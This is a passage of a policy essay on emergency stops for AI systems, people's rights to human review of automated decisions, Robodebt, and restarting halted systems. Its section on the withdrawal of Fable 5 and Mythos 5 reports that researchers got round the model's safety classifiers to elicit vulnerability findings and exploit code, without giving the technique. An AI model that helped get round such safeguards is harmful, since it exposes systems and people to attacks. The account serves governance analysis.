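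Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially no time left to act before the November elections.

Neither kill-switch bill has become law. The House bill was still in committee in mid-September, and Feldgoise and colleagues described the American measures as proposals on 12 November. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce both.

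California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. The order falls well short of giving anyone the power to use one. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed S.B. 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down the model, its training and every derivative they controlled, and to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure.

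### The case for a public power

A firm that stops its own system loses revenue, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on other people. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that the incentives to use a kill switch "are just not aligned", even where one is easy to build. The insurer's product manager, for example, would have waited until a fault was 50% likely instead of 5%. A public authority has more reason to consider the harm to everyone, and Perez's incident record shows that authorities can act quickly. In 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the country on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes.

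Governments can also stop AI systems without a law designed for the purpose, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic. A statute could at least settle who may order a stop, what evidence they need and what right of appeal exists, so people who fear an abusive stop also have a reason to want a law.

A further argument is that no single organisation may be able to stop an agent. When the Conficker worm spread across the internet from November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez would therefore let the authority responsible for an AI system give orders to the firms that supply its computing power, host its model or connect it to tools. The authority could issue an order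 only if it was necessary to avert serious, imminent harm, and would name the activity to stop, give reasons and limit the disruption to other users. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary.

### The case against

Officials may misjudge when to order a stop. They depend on the developer for much of the evidence, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate models themselves. Catastrophic incidents are rare, so most alarms about them will probably be false, as most alarms at the insurer were. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people might have to decide before they have all the information. Waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of an emergency power, so a law has to allow for some mistaken orders and make them easy to reverse.

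Mistakenly stopping a widely used model could be very expensive. TechRepublic notes that the House bill raises concerns about continuity for businesses that depend on such models. If 10,000 firms relied on the insurer's model and each lost 20,000 euros, the cost of a full stop in the earlier example, the total would be 200 million euros. That is more than the damage that would permit an order under the House bill. Suspending one account might cost 20,000 euros. The bill calls for proportionate action, but the difference is large enough to justify making officials explain why a narrower order would not work.

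A government could also use the power against speech or companies it dislikes. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to stop generating and transmitting illegal content, and let regulators suspend a service that refuses to make corrections. Perez describes these provisions as built for information control. A democratic government could also be tempted to misuse a vaguely worded power.

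The House bill offers some protection against wrongful orders, since the Secretary must report each order to Congress and the company can appeal to a federal court. But asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order, and the request fails if the Secretary has not answered after five days. Suspending every order during an appeal would be worse, because a dangerous system could keep running until the appeal was decided. An automatic expiry date, which the bill lacks, would limit the damage from a wrongful order without letting the company delay a justified one.

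A national order may also leave systems in other countries running. Vermeer called a global stop "an almost impossible thing to do". The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, cannot cut off existing copies even if a government orders it to. An article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website describes Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 as quickly catching up with the leading American ones. Customers of a stopped American service might therefore move to a foreign competitor, and an attacker could switch models.

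In September 2026, the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. Its argument, reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026), was that a British switch would not protect the country from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

That is a serious objection to relying on a British switch to stop a superintelligence abroad. It is a much weaker objection to using one for the incidents that have occurred so far, which Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough to handle. If the insurer's agent ran on a server in Britain and paid claims through a British bank, a British authority with the right powers could order the cloud company to shut down the server and the bank to block the payments, without help from the American firm that built the model.

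## How people affected can demand correction or human review

Stopping a system does not help someone whose application it has already refused. That applicant needs a person to review the decision and change it if it is wrong. The organisation also needs to hear the objection, because it may be the first evidence that the system is failing.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to assess applications for housing benefit. The system rejects a cleaner's application because an employer reported April's wages twice, which doubled the cleaner's recorded income for that month. The cleaner has to get through eight stages to have the mistake corrected.

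### From refusal to correction

The city first has to disclose that it used an AI system to help make the decision. Otherwise the cleaner will probably assume that an official read the file, and may not think of a data error. Advice charities also won't realise that refusals from all over the city involved the same system.

The cleaner also needs specific reasons. "We counted 3,600 euros for April, and the limit is 2,400" lets the cleaner, who earned 1,800, see that the income was counted twice, while "Your income is too high" doesn't show what went wrong. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that a master's student filed with Colorado's rule-makers in October 2026, argues that a right to review requires more than an invitation to appeal. People must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. A cleaner who can't do that can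 only reply that the refusal is unfair, which gives a reviewer nothing to check.

The process for objecting has to work for someone with a phone and little free time. In August, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) published draft rules that called for at least two ways to submit a request, a direct link from the refusal notice, few steps, room to add evidence and no obligation to open a new account. If the city accepts objections only through a website that the cleaner can't log into, the cleaner can't reach the remaining stages.

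Ideally, the refusal has no effect until someone has reviewed it. In the meantime, the city can keep paying an existing benefit or make an interim payment on a new application. At 600 euros a month, paying through a 45-day review costs about 900 euros, which the city may never recover if the refusal was right. If the refusal takes effect immediately, the cleaner could lose the flat before winning the review.

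The reviewer must have the power to change the decision and must look at more than the system's output. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines "meaningful human review" similarly. Under the bill, the reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits and principal factors. They must also consider the available primary evidence and not default to the output. Here that evidence is a payslip. A reviewer who checks only the city's database will find the same 3,600 euros and confirm the refusal.

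The city has to answer by a deadline, because for someone waiting for money, silence has the same effect as another refusal. Silence may also block an appeal if the tribunal accepts cases only after the city has given a final answer.

Changing the decision doesn't correct the record behind it. The duplicate wage may already have reached the city's fraud-detection system and the next automatic reassessment, which would then refuse the cleaner again. Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An October version of Colorado's rules would have given an organisation fifteen days to send the person a list of every third party holding data that the organisation doesn't hold itself. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim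 Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that firms can't reasonably trace every supplier that fast, but the cleaner would find it even harder.

The eighth stage is an appeal outside the city government, such as to a tribunal, because the office's own reviewers will probably repeat any mistake it has made about the law.

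If each stage fails one person in ten, and the failures are unrelated, only about 43% of people get through all eight.

### What the main laws provide

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions, as a benefits law might, must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

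Because the rule covers decisions made "solely" by automated means, an organisation might try to avoid it by having an official sign each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A firm that supplied scores to the city could therefore owe duties directly to the cleaner. How much reliance counts as strong is still open to argument in each case.

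In February 2025, the court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on the case of a customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. It held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a copy of the algorithm would not, because few people could understand it. A company that claims trade secrecy must hand the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The cleaner would need to be told only that the system would have approved an April income of 1,800 euros.

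In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22. One would let a firm use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

The AI Act adds rights for people affected by high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. From 2 December 2027, Article 26(11) will require the city to tell the cleaner that it uses such a system. The amendment that postponed the other high-risk duties also postponed this one. Articles 85 and 86, which are in a different chapter, have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the supervising authority about a breach of the Act, but the authority does not have to resolve that person's case. Article 86 entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A city might argue that it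 owes no such explanation until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. Even if it loses that argument, Article 86 does not require anyone to review the decision.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes much further for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions, including changing or abandoning the system if appropriate. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a country that is late, a worker generally can't enforce the directive itself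 against a private platform.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, allows organisations to automate most significant decisions. They must inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards cover only decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

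Colorado's law avoids the difficulty with "solely" by covering any system whose output affects a consequential decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. These include decisions about public benefits and insurance claims, so the insurer from the earlier examples would have to comply if it did business there. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article about hiring, reports that the state's attorney general adopted the detailed rules on 19 November 2026. The rules presume that a score influenced a decision if the organisation reviewed the score before or while deciding. To rebut that presumption, an employer needs evidence of what else the decision-maker looked at, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree.

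Crenshaw objected that an earlier version of this presumption confused correlation with causation, because it also applied to trained reviewers who independently reached the same conclusion as the software. The objection is fair, since distinguishing these reviewers from those who copied the score requires some record of their work, not just the outcome.

After a refusal in Colorado, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. The person can have factual errors in their data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also have a human review the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed seven factors for judging whether a review was reasonable, including the harm, its reversibility and the cost of the review, and required the organisation to prove that a review would be unreasonable.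 It presumed that a review was reasonable if the refusal severely and irreversibly denied a basic human need.

Even so, a review under the draft could be minimal. In one of its examples, a shop refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked as intended. That check would not help the cleaner, because the software worked as intended but used a wrong figure. The draft treated wrong data separately and required a new decision using the corrected figure.

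People in Colorado cannot sue under this law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a firm gets 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The attorney general has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. California's rules start on the same day and require businesses to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, with some exceptions, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The rules cover only systems that decide without real human involvement, and they exclude insurance and public benefits.

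| Law | Covers decisions that a person signs off? | Human review? | Time limit for an answer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the person adds little to the automated result | Yes | One month, or three for complex requests | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 85 and 86 | Yes | No | None | In force, with doubts about Article 86 |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes | Two weeks | National laws were due on 2 December |
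| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Only if the person's part is not meaningful | Yes | One month, or three for complex requests | In force |
| Colorado's law | Yes, if the output influenced the decision | If commercially reasonable | 45 days in the August draft | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

None of the four European and British laws suspends a decision while it is under review, although national rules on benefits sometimes do. Colorado's August draft called for a suspension "where possible".

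### How often a review changes the decision

In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, insurers require doctors to get approval before many treatments and increasingly use AI to assess the requests. KFF, a health policy organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. The figures don't separate automated refusals from human ones.

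The rate for 2025 was lower, at 67%, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). But that figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, so it doesn't show that appeals have become less successful. Kaiser Permanente reversed 40% of the refusals that people appealed, and Centene reversed more than 90%.

A reversal does not prove that the insurer made a mistake, because the appeal may have included a document missing from the original request. The difference hardly matters to the patient, whose treatment was late either way.

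The same data give some support for outside appeals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Two other kinds of US health insurance, Medicaid managed care and the plans sold on the federal marketplace, have no automatic outside review, and their insurers reversed only 47% and 43% of appealed refusals, respectively. Federal inspectors have suggested that insurers look harder at an appeal when they know an outsider will check the result. The programmes also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that automatic outside review caused the difference.

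The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to let users challenge decisions to remove their posts or suspend their accounts, and forbids platforms from deciding these complaints by automated means alone. Users challenged 165 million decisions within two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

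Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, which must be impartial and charge little or nothing (Hughes 2026, *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The number of disputes they reviewed was tiny compared with the roughly 115 million complaints that platforms had turned down.

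The bodies cannot force a platform to comply, and some platforms don't give them the information they need. Hughes runs one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers its disputes about six platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. In the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, it could not review the decision independently because the platform was unable or unwilling to provide the content. Eder, Russo and colleagues likewise found in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that poor participation and information-sharing by platforms limit what the system can achieve.

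We can't infer from the Medicare figures that about four in five of all refusals were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases, more at stake or a doctor willing to fill in the forms. The share of all refusals in 2024 that an appeal would have reversed could be anywhere from about 9%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was right, to about 98%, if every one of them was wrong.

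### Why successful appeals should trigger a halt and a search

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and 4% of them are wrong. Of the 4,000 people wronged, 5% appeal. Even if the reviewers never make a mistake, they correct 200 decisions and leave 3,800 wrong decisions in place.

Better reviewers wouldn't correct any more of these errors, and leaflets that persuaded twice as many people to appeal would correct only another 200. But an automated system tends to repeat its mistakes, so a successful appeal is often evidence that the same error affected people who never complained. If all 4,000 errors came from duplicated wages, and a search of past decisions found 90% of the remaining cases, the city would correct another 3,420 without waiting for anyone to object. That search requires the records described earlier, which store each decision with its data and the version of the system that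 made it.

Overturned decisions should also trigger a restriction or a pause, but only after the reviews are finished, so slow reviews also harm people who never appeal. Suppose the city makes 1,000 decisions a day for 100 days. Each day 40 decisions are wrong, and two of the 40 people affected appeal immediately. Each appeal takes 28 days, and the city stops issuing refusals once ten appeals have succeeded for the same reason. The tenth success comes on day 33, by which time the system has made 1,320 wrong decisions instead of 4,000. If each review took 45 days, the tenth success would come on day 50, after 2,000 wrong decisions.

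The city could act much sooner by counting similar objections as they arrive, without waiting for their outcomes. Ten would arrive within five days, by which time the system would have made 200 wrong decisions. Some may be groundless, because people the system rightly refused will also object. So ten objections might justify only a brief pause in refusals while someone checks a few files.

All of this still relies on people objecting, and appeals alone can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. To find errors that nobody reports, the city can have staff re-examine a random sample of decisions. In a sample of 500, they would expect to find about 20 errors, which would put the true rate between roughly 2% and 6%.

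### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it shows what can happen when an organisation treats each complaint as a problem with one case.

In Australia, the size of a person's benefit depends on their income in each fortnight. The system compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in the tax office's records. If it found a difference and the person didn't supply other evidence, it spread the annual figure evenly over the period of employment shown in the tax records, often the whole year. For example, someone might claim benefits for the first half of a year, then work for thirteen fortnights at 1,000 dollars each. If the records showed the job as lasting all year, averaging would give 500 dollars in every fortnight.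 The person would appear to have hidden 500 dollars in each of the thirteen fortnights when they had no work.

Under the previous system, staff investigated such differences and often asked employers for payroll records. Now the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Early letters directed people to a website and left out the number of the helpline for these cases. Many people paid because they couldn't find the evidence or assumed the government must be right.

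The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, documented the many warnings the government received. In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to cabinet nonetheless stated that no change in the law was needed. By early 2017 the complaints were national news. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he repeated this in later cases.

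The agency accepted such rulings for the individuals concerned but went on averaging everyone else's income. An appeal against Carney's decisions would have taken the question to a higher level and produced a public ruling, but the agency did not appeal. The tribunal's first-level decisions were not public, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn from them. A person could therefore get a debt corrected at any stage up to outside appeal without stopping the scheme.

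In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the social services department draft advice that the method was unlawful. The department never had the advice finalised. The government's own Solicitor-General did not advise that averaging was an insufficient basis for a debt until September 2019, after two people had taken their cases to the Federal Court. In November the agency stopped relying on averaging alone. Eight days later, some 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the court declared by consent that the debt of one of the two, Deanna Amato, was invalid.

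In May 2020 the Australian government announced that it would refund 721 million Australian dollars on 470,000 debts. It could find these debts in its own records, so people did not have to apply. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, and put the unlawful claims at 1.76 billion dollars or more, against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of roughly 751 million. The settlement added 112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million.

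The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Refunds could not reverse all the harm. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

If a rule had tied appeals to the system as a whole, Carney's first ruling would have obliged the agency to suspend averaging until it changed its method or won an appeal. The scheme would then have been suspended for most of its life. Such a rule would sometimes halt a lawful system because one tribunal member made a mistake, but an expedited appeal would limit the harm to the government collecting some debts late.

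### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Robodebt failed partly because the government had removed people from the process, but putting them back may not prevent similar failures. Ben Green's 2022 study, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that took three approaches. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required officials to keep discretion, and some demanded that human involvement be "meaningful". Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and found that people generally can't do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice and overrule good advice, and explanations of the algorithm don't reliably help.

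Newer experiments have had similar results. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between job applicants with the help of a simulated AI system. Without its recommendations, participants chose white and non-white applicants about equally often. When the system was severely biased towards one group, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. In another experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

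These results are discouraging where officials approve a stream of recommendations, which invites automation bias. They are less relevant to appeals. The cleaner's reviewer has a specific objection and a payslip, and so knows where to look. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most of the refusals that people appeal, so reviewers can overrule an earlier decision when somebody gives them a reason.

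Green would keep oversight but make agencies justify it before adopting an algorithm. An agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all, and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's justification. The city could gather some of this evidence cheaply by slipping 50 files with known errors into its reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers caught only ten, the city could not honestly call them a safeguard.

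Palmer, in *The red flag for AI?*, argues that human review before each decision is the wrong control. The title refers to a British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. Palmer thinks organisations can deal better with repeated errors by testing systems beforehand, monitoring them and halting them with circuit breakers. People would still need clear ways to contest a decision and have it corrected quickly. For a small class of decisions with serious effects, Palmer would keep a human who can hear the person affected and change the outcome.

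The Global Privacy Assembly, which brings together data protection authorities, takes nearly the opposite view. In a 2025 resolution that Palmer quotes, it says oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can get redress only after they have felt the effects.

Which of them is right depends largely on whether the effects can be undone. The insurer can easily pay a wrongly rejected claim for a scratched table late, but an evicted tenant can't easily get the flat back. It also depends on which decisions need checking. Reviewing only the 8% of claims that the insurer's system proposes to reject would take eight hours a day, compared with 100 hours for every claim. Palmer's objection is much weaker when handlers review only the rejections, though even 48 plausible rejections a day may dull a handler's attention.

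Suspending a refusal when someone objects partly addresses both arguments. Nobody has to check every decision, and the reviewer sees a disputed one before it causes harm. But this fails people who don't object, who often have the least time, confidence or command of the language. For decisions that could leave someone without a home, the city should have a person speak to the applicant before refusing, even though this will be slower.

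Palmer also suggests that a genuinely different AI model could do the reviewing, so that human capacity wouldn't limit it. Colorado's August draft would have forbidden automated help in a human review, presumably to stop the reviewer from simply deferring to another machine. A second model carries less risk when it searches all the correct decisions and the 3,800 wrong ones that nobody appealed for cases like those reviewers have already overturned. Staff could never read that many files, and a person would still check each case the model found before the city reopened it.

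## Restarting, working without the system, and rehearsing the stop

Reviewers can correct an AI system's past decisions while it is stopped, but someone eventually has to decide whether it may be restarted. Resetting a machine's emergency stop must not restart the motor, because the person at the button may not see that a colleague at the other end still has a hand in the rollers.

Software also needs separate steps for resetting and restarting. Suppose the insurer restores its claims agent's credentials on Friday and the agent begins work at once. It sends every letter frozen since Wednesday, including the wrong rejections, chases surveyors about appointments that have passed, and decides the two-day backlog of claims at full speed. If the agent stays idle after the reset, engineers can clear the bad letters and expired tasks from the queues and test the repair before anyone restarts the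 agent.

### What a restart needs

None of the forty laws and codes that Perez examined specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. An organisation therefore has to set its own conditions, preferably before an incident.

| Condition | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| A cause found, or at least bounded | The fault affects only water-damage claims under the reworded policy |
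| A tested repair | The system decides 300 old water-damage claims, and handlers check the results |
| A named approver | The chief risk officer signs after reading the test results |
| A staged return | The system gets 5% of water-damage claims, then 25%, then all |
| Closer monitoring | Handlers check every rejection before the letter goes out |
| A condition for stopping again | The software holds all rejections if handlers overturn four of the first 50 |

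If the system decides all 300 test claims correctly, the insurer can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such claims is below 1%. The last condition is slightly stricter than the circuit breaker's usual limit of five in 50. A system working normally, with 2% of its rejections overturned, would still reach four in 50 only about 2% of the time.

Narrowing down the cause of a failure can be enough to restart a system, because a full explanation may take months. In January 2013 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 787 after two incidents with its lithium-ion batteries. According to Perez, it let flights resume once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method, without waiting for the accident investigation to finish. The Boeing 737 MAX stayed on the ground for twenty months from March 2019 because its fault involved software, a sensor, the pilots and the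 certification process, and its return required a software change, new training and recertification.

Neither grounding order set a date for the return to service. A firm that promises customers a restart date gives its engineers a reason to approve the repair by then, even if it is inadequate. The firm can instead promise a date for the next decision on whether to restart, so that nobody forgets the halted system.

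Before it restarts, the insurer should tell the bank, the mailing contractor and the model's provider, so that they can expect the extra traffic and watch for anything odd. It should also tell the handler who noticed the fault what caused it, because the handler may know whether the repair makes sense. Customers need to know if their claim was handled late or wrongly. Regulators may be entitled to a report too. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days at most, within 10 if someone has died, and within two if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. Other firms that use the same model need to be warned much sooner than that.

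### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two widely discussed models and then restore them, all within three weeks. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests.

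On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told government officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government then called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe.

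The models were still running when the 90 minutes ended. A formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. That was about nine hours after the telephone call and a little over four and a half hours after the directive.

The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that cutting off everyone had been the government's real goal. If Swire is right, a better way to check nationality would not have satisfied the officials.

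#### The dispute over the evidence

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same ones, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents.

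Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors could get round the safeguards, but its directive contained no specific evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access. Officials also complained that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

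The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic's defence fits poorly with its marketing, since the company described its model as uniquely dangerous and the bypass as trivial. The two claims are compatible if the bypass reached only harmless abilities. Anthropic says this was the case, because its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably innocent, and the technique got only requests of that kind through.

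The public evidence favors Anthropic's claim that this technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government may have had unpublished evidence. Officials also had to decide before anyone had finished testing. A small chance of very serious harm could have justified a pause of a day or two while experts repeated Amazon's test. It is harder to see how the same evidence justified keeping the public model offline for more than two weeks.

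#### What happened to customers

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that developers found automated work frozen partway through a task, and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Security teams lost a tool they had been using to find flaws before attackers did. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

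Customers of Notion, which makes note and document software, had a much easier time. About an hour after Fable 5 went offline, Notion announced that customised agents set to use it would run on the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status notices, classed the disruption as minor. The substitution worked because the directive did not cover Anthropic's other models, and it would have failed if Anthropic's whole service had gone offline.

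#### The return

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud companies' versions to follow.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic says researchers at the US Department of Commerce tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The company also began setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of new bypasses, and invited outside researchers to submit them.

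The restart thus followed a tested repair of a problem with a bounded cause, and it happened in stages with closer monitoring, but it was less clear who had to approve it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls, but three days earlier Axios had reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to agree. A customer trying to plan could not have known whose approval was missing.

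The restart also came without an agreed condition for stopping again. Anthropic and several partners began to draft a scale for the severity of a bypass. The rating would depend on how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily people can find the technique. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on added ability. But the scale is voluntary, so governments don't have to use it.

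### Keeping the work going

Notion could switch models because it had a replacement ready. The insurer, which has to keep paying claims, can prepare four kinds of fallback.

The most dependable fallback is a manual procedure. If 40 handlers drop their other work for seven hours a day and each claim takes 40 minutes, they can decide 420 of the day's 600 claims. The other 180 wait, so a five-day halt leaves 900 undecided. The handlers need written instructions, a copy of the policies they can open without the agent, and a way to find claims for burst pipes and fire damage so they can decide those first.

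A simpler, rule-based version can handle the rest. It might pay any claim below 500 euros if the policy is in force, covers that type of damage and has had no other claim that year. The rules should only approve claims and pass all others to a handler, so that a crude rule cannot reject a claim. If 30% of claims qualify, this version settles 180 a day and the backlog stops growing. If 5% of those payments are undeserved and average 300 euros, the rules cost 2,700 euros a day.

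A second supplier helps if the first one's model is faulty or unavailable. It would not have helped with the reworded water-damage clause if its model had misread the clause too. The insurer has to test the second model on its own claims beforehand, since a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. Whoever orders a pause also has to turn off any automatic switch to another supplier, or the second model will keep the faulty process running.

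Two suppliers may also fail together. GRC Report's *Anthropic's Shutdown Exposed a New Concentration Risk* notes that a firm can use several clouds and vendors and still depend on a few models from a few companies and jurisdictions. A second American model would offer little protection if an American order covered several suppliers. An open-weight model on the insurer's own servers would avoid that problem, but the insurer would have to run and secure it.

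All this assumes that the staff can still decide a claim themselves. Handlers who only check the system's rejections get little practice at assessing a flooded kitchen from photographs, and new recruits may never have done it. The insurer could give its staff 5% of claims, or 30 a day, to decide without seeing the system's answer. At 40 minutes each, these would take 20 hours a day, about 7% of the handlers' time. Comparing the staff's decisions with the system's would also reveal errors that nobody had reported.

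### How dependence delays a stop

The insurer might try to save money by cutting that 7% and many of the handlers. Suppose it reduces the number of handlers from 40 to 10. They can then decide only 105 claims a day by hand, and the cost of a full stop rises from 20,000 euros to, say, 300,000. A faulty batch still does 400,000 euros of harm, so stopping is justified only when the probability of a fault is at least 75%, up from 5%.

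In the earlier example, two independent alarms together raised that probability to about 69%. The insurer should then stop at once if it has 40 handlers, but with 10, continuing has an expected loss of about 277,000 euros. That is less than the cost of stopping, so even a conscientious manager would let the system run. The job cuts alone made the stop too expensive to use, although the button and alarms were unchanged, and whoever approved the cuts probably never counted that cost.

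The losses can also continue after the halt ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Customers who leave an AI provider for a competitor during a halt may not return either, which gives the provider another reason to hesitate before stopping its system.

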